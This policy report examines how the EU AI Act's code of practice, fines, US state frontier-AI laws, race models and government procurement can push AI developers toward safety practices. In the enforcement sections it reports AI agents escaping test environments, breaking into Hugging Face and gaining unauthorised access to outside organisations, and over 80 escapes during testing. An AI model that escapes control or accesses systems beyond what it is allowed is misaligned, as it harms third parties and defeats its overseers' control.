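Refusing the code can also increase a developer's risk of being fined for bad answers, even though the maximum fine is the same for everyone, because a developer that receives more requests has more chances to give an incomplete reply.

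Developers have some protection against an unfair decision. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The risk of an increase should discourage weak appeals.

### Full signature, one chapter or none

Developers have so far made three different choices, and the table shows how each affects a company whose models have systemic risk.

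| | Full signature (OpenAI) | Safety chapter only (xAI) | No signature (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 |
| Proof on transparency and copyright | Following the code | Adequate alternative | Adequate alternative |
| Proof on safety and security | Following the code | Following the code | Adequate alternative |
| Code commitments that count when the Commission sets a fine | All three chapters | Safety chapter | None |
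| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same | The same |

In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list has become shorter since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 in the first group. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but all the large companies that Euronews named were still on the list a year later. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on it.

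Microsoft and Amazon signed this code but did not join the White House accord, while Meta did the reverse. Companies evidently judge each agreement by its text and consequences, so a company's refusal of one is a poor guide to whether it will accept another.

xAI's partial signature dates from July 2025. The Commission responded by removing only the matching benefits: xAI can use the code to show compliance on safety, but must find other means for transparency and copyright. This is a sensible way to treat a partial refusal. If the Commission had accepted only complete signatures, a developer that disliked the copyright chapter would have had a reason to reject the safety chapter as well. For a regulator worried mainly about severe harm, xAI also kept the right chapter.

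Meta refused to sign any part of the code that same month. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*, Meta cited legal uncertainties and measures that it believed went beyond the scope of the Act. The Commission says that developers that do not sign still have the same duties and must prove compliance in another way, probably under closer scrutiny.

Meta's complaint about scope is the better of the two. A signatory agrees to be monitored against the code's detailed text, so if a measure in that text goes further than the Act, the signatory has accepted work that no legislature required. By not signing, Meta can still argue, in court if necessary, that the Act does not require the measure. Meta still cannot ignore the measure, because a gap analysis would have to account for it.

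Refusing to sign is harder to understand as a response to legal uncertainty. Meta turned down a detailed text that the Commission has already accepted, and must now rely on officials' judgement of whatever it does instead. That could still be a reasonable choice for a company with plenty of lawyers and strong views on what the Act means, but it would be much more expensive for a smaller developer.

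Meta has not changed its position on this code, but it has signed a separate EU code on marking and labelling AI-generated content (European Commission, 2026). That code supports Article 50 of the Act, which concerns what models produce, and according to PPC Land, signing one code and refusing the other is not contradictory. The signature suggests that Meta does not object to EU codes in general. Signing probably also required little extra work. Reinisch (2026), writing on Meta's behalf in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, says the company had been working on identifying and labelling such content since February 2024.

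### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Act does not yet fully bind every model in use. Before enforcement began, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems through a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The rules for systems such as those used in hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

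The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer more questions, about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access they give to outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions cover several practices that governments elsewhere only recommend.

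More than 30 companies received requests about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required form on their training data or had not answered informal questions. The September list included only 21 signatories of the copyright chapter, so at least ten of the recipients had probably not signed it, but Virkkunen's explanation did not mention whether they had signed.

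Some of the most advanced developers did not receive safety requests because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Signing might indirectly help a company avoid such requests, since signatories meet the AI Office regularly, but signatories can still be investigated. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

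*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two cases. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Both had signed the code, yet after these incidents they received the kind of scrutiny that the Commission had told non-signatories to expect.

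It is harder to say whether Meta has had more scrutiny than they have. Meta disclosed a similar incident, but it did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted it, and Virkkunen has not named the recipients of its requests. A fair comparison would need the number and length of requests to each developer, adjusted for its incidents and the models it offers. The Commission could publish those numbers without revealing trade secrets.

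The October cases may also show how far the Act reaches. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Commission could have trouble fining a developer for an escape during a test, however serious the damage. A commitment in the code to contain models during testing would then go further than the Act, the kind of mismatch Meta complained about. Exempting testing would also be odd from a safety standpoint, because testing is when developers are most likely to discover what a new model can do.

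None of these accounts, including Mätzler's of 2 December, mentions a fine. That is unsurprising after four months. According to Euractiv, a company risks a fine only if it ignores both a first and a second request. The Commission can also evaluate models itself or ask for specific changes. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers in September that the Commission can restrict or recall a model "in extreme cases". So far, the main burdens on developers have been answering requests and worrying about what comes next.

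### How voluntary the code is

The legal duties and fines behind the code are not a penalty for refusing to sign it, because they would apply even if the code did not exist. Every developer would still have to document its models, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with systemic risk would still have to test them, reduce the risks, report incidents and maintain good security. The Commission could still demand information and impose the same fines. Meta would face all of this without a code, so these burdens do not support the reasonable suspicion that the code is voluntary in name only.

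The consequences of declining are much smaller. A developer that declines faces the gap analysis and probably extra requests, has no code commitments to cite when the Commission sets a fine, and loses a seat on the signatories' taskforce. Some of this results from choosing a different method, since any regulator has to ask more questions about a security system it has never seen. Signing is also a burden, because signatories must carry out the code's measures. A developer with good but different safety practices might find refusing less of a burden overall.

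The code is legally voluntary, but it has more weight in practice than that suggests. *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations*, a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss, says "The Code is King". The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but they show how it intends to enforce the Act. Because the Commission suggests comparing alternatives with the code, the code becomes the starting point for judging them, and officials could easily come to treat each difference as a defect.

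Limited staff would make this more likely. Assessing an unfamiliar safety method takes longer than checking a developer against a familiar text, and in June 2026 only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But the office can consult a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, which is more expertise than most regulators could draw on.

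If the AI Office accepts an alternative that differs from the code in substance, such as a security system that omits several of the code's measures but protects the weights equally well, developers will know that they have a choice. Meta will have gained little by refusing to sign, and taken on extra paperwork, if the office approves only measures that are essentially the same as the code's.

Outsiders may not learn whether the AI Office accepts a non-signatory's alternative to the code, because Article 55 protects the information developers submit under it, including trade secrets. The office could still publish a short assessment of each alternative, leaving out security details. Other developers would then know what the office accepts, and the public could see whether a company that refused the code had adopted something as good.

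## Fines: how large they must be to change a developer's choice

A fine can influence a developer that does not care about bad publicity, but only if the fine is large enough. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard way of working out how large in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated an offence as a gamble, in which the offender gains something and runs some risk of punishment. A company that cares only about its average profit will comply when

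p × F > G

The fine F must exceed G divided by p, where G is what the company gains by declining and p is the chance that the regulator penalises it for declining. Becker also allowed for attitudes to risk, since a smaller fine is enough to make a company that dislikes risk comply.

Suppose declining an outside audit lets a developer release a model some weeks earlier, and the head start is worth €200 million. If the chance of a penalty is one in four, the fine must exceed €800 million, because a fine of exactly that amount would cost the developer €200 million on average and only cancel the gain. A fine of €200 million, equal to the gain, would still leave the developer €150 million ahead on average, because it has three chances in four of paying nothing.

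In this example, nearly all the developer's gain from refusing an audit comes from saving time. An audit also requires fees and staff hours, but these are probably small for a frontier developer compared with several weeks' lead over a rival. A regulator that makes audits quicker can therefore set a smaller fine. If auditors could finish before the planned release date, the gain from refusing might fall to €5 million, and a fine just over €20 million would be enough.

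### Why the chance of a penalty is uncertain

For most offences, p, the probability of a fine, depends mainly on whether anyone notices. A developer that declines a recommended practice does so openly, but it may still avoid a fine if the regulator accepts its alternative, decides not to bring a case, or loses on appeal. If the regulator rejects half of all alternatives, brings cases over 70% of the ones it rejects and wins 70% of those cases, p is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about one in four.

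Doubling p to one in two would halve the necessary fine to €400 million. The regulator could raise p by bringing more cases and preparing them better. It could also reject more alternatives, but then it would start to punish developers whose alternatives were adequate.

Delay helps the developer because a head start earns money at once, while a contested fine may take years to collect. If the developer can earn 10% a year on its money in the meantime, a fine of €800 million payable in five years costs it only about €497 million today. The fine would have to be nearly €1.3 billion to have the same effect as €800 million paid immediately.

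In Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, the best fine depends on the harm to other people, so an offender who gains more than that harm will still commit the offence and pay the fine. This approach is attractive for recommended practices, because a recommendation may be wrong for a particular company. If refusing the audit added €40 million to the expected harm to others, a €160 million fine with a one-in-four chance of being imposed would make the developer bear that harm. A developer with €200 million to gain would still refuse, and on these figures it should. But nobody can estimate the harm from an unaudited frontier model with anything like this precision. A regulator that fears a catastrophe will probably prefer to base the fine on the developer's gain, which is at least a commercial sum that accountants could try to estimate.

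### Flat caps and turnover caps

Legislators usually set a maximum fine, and the type of maximum matters a lot for a large company. The table compares a flat cap of €1 million with the EU's cap for general-purpose AI models. The EU fine applies to breaches of the AI Act, not to refusing the Code of Practice, but a legislature could use the same formula for a refusal.

| | Company with €40 billion turnover | Company with €100 million turnover |
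|---|---|---|
| Flat cap of €1 million | €1 million (0.0025% of turnover) | €1 million (1% of turnover) |
| 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €1.2 billion (3% of turnover) | €15 million (15% of turnover) |

The flat cap cannot deter the large company from taking a €200 million gain, even if the regulator penalises every refusal. The turnover cap can, because a one-in-four chance of paying €1.2 billion costs the company €300 million on average, €100 million more than it gains. The turnover cap would still deter the company as long as the chance of paying was above one in six.

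To change the developer's choice, the regulator would have to impose more than two-thirds of the maximum fine, which it might hesitate to do for a first refusal. A five-year delay would also raise the necessary fine above the €1.2 billion cap.

For the small company, 3% of turnover is only €3 million, so the €15 million alternative applies. That is 15% of its annual turnover, which could wipe out several years' profit or force an unprofitable company to close. The American state laws described below avoid this by applying most of their duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

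Turnover is also a poor guide to what a company gains by declining. A young AI laboratory might have €100 million in sales and several billion from investors who expect it to lead the field. If a head start were also worth €200 million to this laboratory, a one-in-four chance of the same €15 million maximum fine would cost it only €3.75 million on average, so a fine that could close an ordinary business would have little effect on its decision. Conversely, if a company earns most of its money from advertising or cloud computing, 3% of its turnover may be far more than it could gain from skipping an audit.

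### What three American states punish

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law that includes fines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, has the same $1 million and $3 million limits, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines in California and Illinois, and New York's law also authorizes its attorney general to sue.

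| Law | In force | Maximum fine | Conduct that triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or send a required document; making a misleading statement about severe risks; failing to report a serious incident; breaking one's own safety framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | The same four |
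| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | The same four, plus failing to have an annual independent audit |

None of these states lists declining an outside body's recommendation as a violation. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and the commitments in them then become legally binding, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The laws therefore mostly punish developers for publishing nothing or for not following what they published.

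Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own commitment to outside testing, but not for declining to make one. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the final text of the law leaves the use of third-party evaluators optional and requires developers only to disclose whether they used them. Suppose one developer says in its framework that outsiders will test every new model, then releases a model without such a test. California could fine it. If a second developer's framework says that it relies on its own staff, California could not fine it for releasing a model without an outside test.

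This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks modest. A developer can also change its framework before it breaks an inconvenient commitment. The version of the Illinois bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows this if the developer publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. This duty to explain is small, and it has the same weakness as the British code for company boards, since nobody has to approve the justification. New York's law reduces the problem a little by requiring more detailed frameworks than California's does.

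The audit rule in Illinois is the exception. From 2028, a large frontier developer that refuses an annual audit will risk a fine of $1 million, and then up to $3 million for each later violation. The audit will then be a legal requirement there rather than a recommended practice. A missing audit is easy to prove, so p should be high, and a $3 million fine may be enough to deter a company that only wants to save the auditor's fee. It will not deter a company that expects the audit to delay a valuable release or reveal an expensive problem. METR notes that the auditors will check whether the developer followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. This makes the audit less likely to reveal an expensive problem and the rule easier to accept.

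Both of the older laws once had larger fines. A bill analysis from the California Legislature records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislature cut the RAISE Act's maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These cuts matter little for the largest developers, which might gain hundreds of millions of dollars by declining a practice. Even a $30 million fine, at a one-in-four chance, would cost them only $7.5 million on average. But for a developer that would save $5 million by declining, the difference between a $30 million fine and a $3 million one could change the decision.

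CSIS finds that the strictest state bills have failed and that the bills that passed match what the industry already does. If this continues, the fines that legislatures can pass will be too small to change a large company's behaviour.

### Counting violations

A small maximum fine per violation can still produce a large total if one refusal counts as many violations. The state laws set an amount per violation, but their penalty clauses do not specify whether a year-long refusal is one violation or 365.

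The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from mid-2026, would impose fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company that refused to comply for a year could owe up to $365 million. The draft would also require large frontier developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation within a year of enactment and every six months after that, so a developer that refused to hire one could face daily fines.

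The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft may be less strict than the state laws, because two states set a higher maximum for repeat violations and the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. The draft could be less strict if courts find several violations in a single day under state law. A developer planning its budget would probably worry more about the federal wording, because its daily total is certain regardless of how a court counts violations.

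Daily fines suit an ongoing refusal, such as going without an auditor. They are less useful against a developer that skips a test to release a model before its competitors. The developer could do the test a month later, owe about $30 million in fines, and keep the lead it had gained.

### Anthropic's proposal for revenue-based fines

Anthropic has supported larger fines, though it would be liable for them itself. In June 2026 it asked Congress for a federal law with civil penalties based on a developer's global annual revenue, rising with repeated violations, Quartz reports. The law would require developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results, have at least one independent evaluator review them and protect their model weights. It would also let the government block dangerous releases.

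The effect of a fine based on turnover would depend mostly on the percentage. For the company with €40 billion in turnover, a fine of 0.1% would be €40 million, and the fine would have to be 2% to reach the €800 million of the earlier example. Penalties that rise with each violation would work against a company that refuses an evaluator every year. But in a race to release a model, most of the gain may come from the first violation, when the fine is lowest.

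Anthropic's proposal would cover developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, if they train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, but a fine based on revenue would be small for that laboratory. Congress would need to add a minimum amount, as the EU did, or base the fine on spending as well.

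Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules, since it already publishes a safety framework and might find them easier to follow than some competitors. It has also had incidents of its own and could have been an early target for fines. The proposal should be judged on whether the fines would work, and fines tied to revenue would clearly work better than a flat $1 million.

### Enforcement so far

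New York and Illinois cannot fine anyone under their new laws until 2027, but California has been able to since January 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law, SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

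The more serious test was OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in in July. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The hack may have fallen outside the law because the amendments that cut the fine also limited several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In August OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

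California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws, including the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices.

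Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control during tests, but had told the public about only 27. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. Counting one violation for every customer misled about safety would produce a far larger total. Surrendering profits could cost the defendants more than the fines, but as in the €200 million example, taking back the gain deters only a company that is almost certain it will be penalised.

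The unfair competition claim resembles the state AI laws in one respect, because Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. The nuisance claim could cover more conduct, because it concerns the public danger of developing models without enough safeguards, regardless of what the company said about them. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

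By early December 2026, neither episode had led to a fine under SB 53, and the EU had not fined a developer under the AI Act. Developers therefore have almost no evidence from which to estimate p. Some may assume that it is close to zero, in which case even a very high maximum fine would have little effect until a regulator imposed a large fine, and that first fine could change more behaviour than passing the law did.

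### How a race changes the calculation

In Becker's condition, the gain from declining a safety practice is fixed. In a race, the gain depends on what rivals do, because a company that takes precautions can lose the whole market to one that does not. The computer scientist The Anh Han has modelled this mathematically with Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts in a series of papers, beginning with *To Regulate or Not* (2020).

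In the basic model, two companies race to be first with a powerful AI application. In each round, a company either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. Both companies earn money from products during the race. The first to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize, and companies that finish together share it. A company that skips precautions runs a risk, r, of a disaster in which it loses what it has won. The model then simulates how each behaviour spreads through a large population of companies that tend to copy higher-earning competitors.

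Suppose that an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, that r is 50%, and that the race is short, so the prize matters far more than sales along the way. The model measures earnings per unit of time, so finishing early is valuable in itself. If the prize is worth 100 points over the time a safe company needs to win it, two safe companies, which finish together, earn 50 each. An unsafe company racing a safe one takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 points, but the risk of disaster halves the expected value to 75. Two unsafe companies share those 75 points, earning 37.5 each.

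| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Company is unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

A company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Yet each company earns 50 points if both are safe and only 37.5 if both are unsafe, so both would prefer the safe outcome, but neither can bring it about alone.

With the payoffs in the table, a regulator that fined every unsafe company would have to set the fine above 25 points to make safety the better choice for a company whose rival is safe, and above 37.5 points if the rival is unsafe. Getting the first companies to comply is therefore harder than keeping them compliant once the others have joined. If an unsafe company had only a one-in-four chance of being fined, the fines would have to be four times as large, which is comparable to the value of the prize. An ordinary statutory maximum is unlikely to be that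 high for a technology worth as much as frontier AI.

### When punishment helps and when it over-regulates

The result depends heavily on r, the risk of disaster. If s is the speed of an unsafe company relative to a safe one, two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones when r is above 1 − 1/s, which is about 33% when s is 1.5. But safe behaviour spreads without any help only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78% at the same speed. Above that level, a safe company earns more on average than an unsafe one when half of its rivals are safe.

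When the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, companies in the model race although they would all be better off being careful, and punishing unsafe companies can help. Above 78%, the danger to the company itself is enough to make it careful, so punishment adds little. Below 33%, companies earn more by racing, even after allowing for disasters. Forcing them to be safe then slows innovation for too little benefit, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

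*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021), by the same four researchers, studies punishment that slows an unsafe company down. Such punishment helps in the middle range of risk and does harm in the low range. Rewards for safe companies can increase safety in several of the same situations without causing over-regulation. A government could offer faster approval or a tax credit to developers that accept audits, though it would be rewarding some companies for what they would have done anyway.

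The length of the race matters too. In a long race, sales along the way count for more than the distant prize, and companies have time to respond to each other's behaviour. *To Regulate or Not* finds conditions in which companies in long races are too cautious and would be better off if risk were encouraged. A regulator would need to know both the risk and the length of the race to choose the right policy, and experts on frontier AI disagree widely about both.

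### Pledges with a sanction for breaking them

One way around this ignorance is to punish only companies that promise to take precautions and then break the promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and colleagues, 2022) models companies that can either go their own way or make a binding agreement to take precautions. Other companies or a government then punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Companies can stay out and develop quickly when the risk is low, but they have a reason to join when racing would hurt them all, and the sanction makes their promises believable.

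This supports fining companies for breaking their own safety frameworks, as the three states do. It is less useful for dealing with a company that never commits to a framework, because such a fine cannot apply to it.

Whether such a company joins depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In the example above, two companies earn 50 points each if they make a binding agreement and 37.5 if they race. Each should agree if it believes that refusing would start a race. But if its rival will stay safe regardless, it earns 75 by refusing. A pledge is therefore more likely to attract every company if it binds each one only once its main rivals have signed. If the commitments in the White House accord had been expensive and strictly enforced, the six signatories would have given Microsoft and Amazon an advantage.

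A government that wants the last few companies to join can also make staying out more burdensome. The EU does this mildly by requiring extra paperwork from non-signatories.

### What the race models leave out

The risk levels in the example are extremely high, and for most products, no company would knowingly accept a 50% chance of disaster. If the chance were 5%, two unsafe companies would earn about 71 points each instead of 50, and any punishment would count as over-regulation in the model.

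That conclusion depends on the model counting only the companies' own losses. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han and colleagues also tried a version in which one company's disaster sets back the others. The results were similar, but this version also left out harm to the public. If a disaster's harm to people outside the race were more than about six times the value of the prize, racing would do more harm than good in this example even at a risk of 5%. An engineered epidemic could easily do that much harm. The models are therefore much more useful for explaining why companies race than for deciding how much racing a government should allow.

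The companies in the basic model are also alike and equally likely to meet. Frontier AI has a handful of developers of very different sizes, some of which supply computing power to the others or own shares in them. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022), found that the conflict between private and common interests shrinks when some companies have far more connections and influence than others. A regulator might then achieve most of its aim by persuading or penalising a few leaders. This fits frontier AI reasonably well, though a fixed fine is least likely to affect the leaders.

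Han and colleagues turned to theory partly because data on the supposed race were hard to get. The percentages above therefore come from assumptions about speed and reward, which makes them unsuitable for setting an actual fine.

Most importantly for recommended practices, the model assumes that each company is either safe or unsafe and that the punishment falls on the unsafe ones. A regulator that fines refusals knows only which practice a developer declined, which is much weaker evidence of whether the developer is safe than the model assumes.

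## Government contracts: excluding or disfavouring developers that decline

A government that buys AI can often choose other developers under rules it already has, whereas fining a developer requires a legislature to pass a law first. The government can refuse bids from developers that decline a recommended practice, score their bids lower, require the practice in the contract, or bar the company from all government work. These options differ mainly in how much an official must prove and when the company can object. The table describes US federal purchasing, where a contracting officer is the official authorised to sign and end contracts.

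| Device | Who decides | Proof needed | How a firm can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of bidding | The agency sets it and the contracting officer applies it | A certificate, audit report or signed statement from the bidder | Protest before bids close, to the agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Points in scoring | The agency's evaluators and the official who picks the winner | Evidence in the bid, judged by published criteria | Protest to the same bodies after the award |
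| Contract clause with termination | The contracting officer | Proof from the government that the supplier broke the clause | Appeal to a contract appeals board within 90 days, or sue within a year |
| Debarment | A debarring official at the agency | A conviction or civil judgment, or evidence that serious misconduct is more likely than not | Respond within 30 days of the notice, then go to federal court |

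A condition of bidding is the easiest to apply, because the agency only has to check whether a developer has an audit certificate. Federal law lets an agency restrict competition only as far as its own needs require, so the condition should relate to what the agency is buying. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, could easily justify an outside check on the security of a model that will read patients' records. It would have more trouble justifying an audit of the developer's unreleased models. A developer can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which has 100 days to decide. The GAO reports that in fiscal year 2024 it upheld 16% of the protests it decided on the merits, but 52% of protesters got some relief, often because the agency changed course before the GAO ruled.

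When an agency awards points for a safety practice, a developer that declines it can still win by bidding low enough. Suppose the agency awards 50 points for quality, 40 for price and 10 for having an independent audit. The lowest bid gets all 40 price points, and a higher bid gets proportionally fewer. If two developers score equally on quality and the audited one bids $100 million, the other must bid less than $75 million to win, because at $75 million its ten-point lead on price only cancels the ten points it lost on the audit. Declining the audit therefore costs it over $25 million on this contract. The agency could also give six or seven of the ten points to a developer with a decent alternative to the audit, which a yes-or-no condition does not allow.

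A contract clause governs a developer's conduct after the award. If a developer agrees to annual audits and stops after the first, the contracting officer would normally give it at least ten days to fix the problem. If the problem remained, the officer could end the contract and charge the developer for the extra cost of a replacement. Like the state laws on safety frameworks, a clause applies only to companies that made a commitment.

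Debarment is poorly suited to punishing developers that decline recommended safety practices. It usually bars a company from contracts across the federal government for up to three years, and the purchasing regulations permit it only to protect the government, not to punish. The listed causes do not include declining voluntary advice, so an official would have to rely on a catch-all for conduct so serious that it casts doubt on whether the company is honest and competent enough to hold a contract. Openly refusing an audit probably would not meet that test, though lying about one might.

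### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has made a set of recommended security practices a condition of winning some contracts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology cannot make private companies follow its security guidance, but since the end of 2017 defence contracts have required suppliers that handle sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 of its requirements. At first, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the requirements consistently. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires a company to have a current security assessment before it can win a contract that calls for one.

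The table gives the levels and the cost estimates in the department's rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

| Level | Requirements | Who checks | Estimated cost to a small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The company, every year | About $6,000 a year |
| 2, self-assessed | 110 | The company, every three years | About $37,000 over three years |
| 2, certified | 110 | An accredited private assessor, every three years | About $105,000 over three years |
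| 3 | 134 | A government team, after level 2 certification | About $2.7 million for extra controls, then $490,000 a year |

The estimates for the first two levels exclude the cost of the security measures themselves because suppliers were already required to have them. A supplier that never installed them faces a much larger bill. The certificate alone is a heavier burden for small suppliers. At about $35,000 a year, it would take 7% of the revenue of a machine shop with $500,000 in defence sales, but 0.07% for a company with $50 million.

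The department spread the change over three years. Self-assessments began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025. Private certification was scheduled to follow a year later and level 3 a year after that, with all relevant contracts covered from 10 November 2028. A company that narrowly misses level 2 can get a conditional certificate if it scores at least 80%. It must then fix the remaining gaps within 180 days, though some requirements are too important to postpone.

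Under the programme, a supplier can also ask the department's chief information officer to accept a different but equally effective measure. If the officer agrees, assessors must treat the requirement as met. A company that disputes an assessment appeals first to the assessor's firm and then to the body that accredits assessors. Assessors may not certify a company they have recently helped to prepare. An AI audit scheme could copy all of these rules.

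A senior official at each supplier must affirm every year that the company still complies. A false affirmation can violate the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The Justice Department had already used that law against false security scores. In March 2025, it announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, would pay $4.6 million. The company had given itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant it hired later calculated the score as −142, and the company corrected the official record only after receiving a subpoena.

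This combination removes the incentive to promise nothing, which suppliers have when a regulator punishes only broken promises. A defence supplier that promises nothing loses the contract, and one that lies risks triple damages, so installing the security is usually the cheapest way to keep the business. It is too early to know whether fewer suppliers will lose data as a result, because private certification was due to become a routine contract condition only in November 2026. The effect will also be hard to isolate, because suppliers were facing more attacks and more prosecutions over the same years.

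### Private inspectors for Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for about a quarter of American hospital care. To receive its payments, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can show that it does by passing a state agency's inspection or by paying for accreditation from a private body, such as the Joint Commission, whose standards the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has approved. CMS treats accredited hospitals as meeting the conditions. State inspectors visit a sample of them soon afterwards to check the accreditor's work.

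The GAO examined 500 of those checks from 2000 to 2002 in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). State inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them in 123 (78%) of those. Some problems may have arisen between the two visits, and state inspectors also make mistakes, but neither seems likely to explain most of the gap. CMS could not withdraw the Joint Commission's authority at the time, because it came directly from a 1965 statute. Congress changed the law in 2008, and the Joint Commission must now apply for approval like its rivals.

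Missed deficiencies matter most if they harm patients. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspection. The study used records of 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over, admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common types of surgery, and adjusted for how ill the patients were. It also compared patients' ratings of their hospitals.

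| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in medical deaths, one patient in 250, did not meet the strict threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. The difference in medical readmissions met it, as did the better patient ratings at state-inspected hospitals. Joint Commission hospitals did no better than hospitals with other private accreditors.

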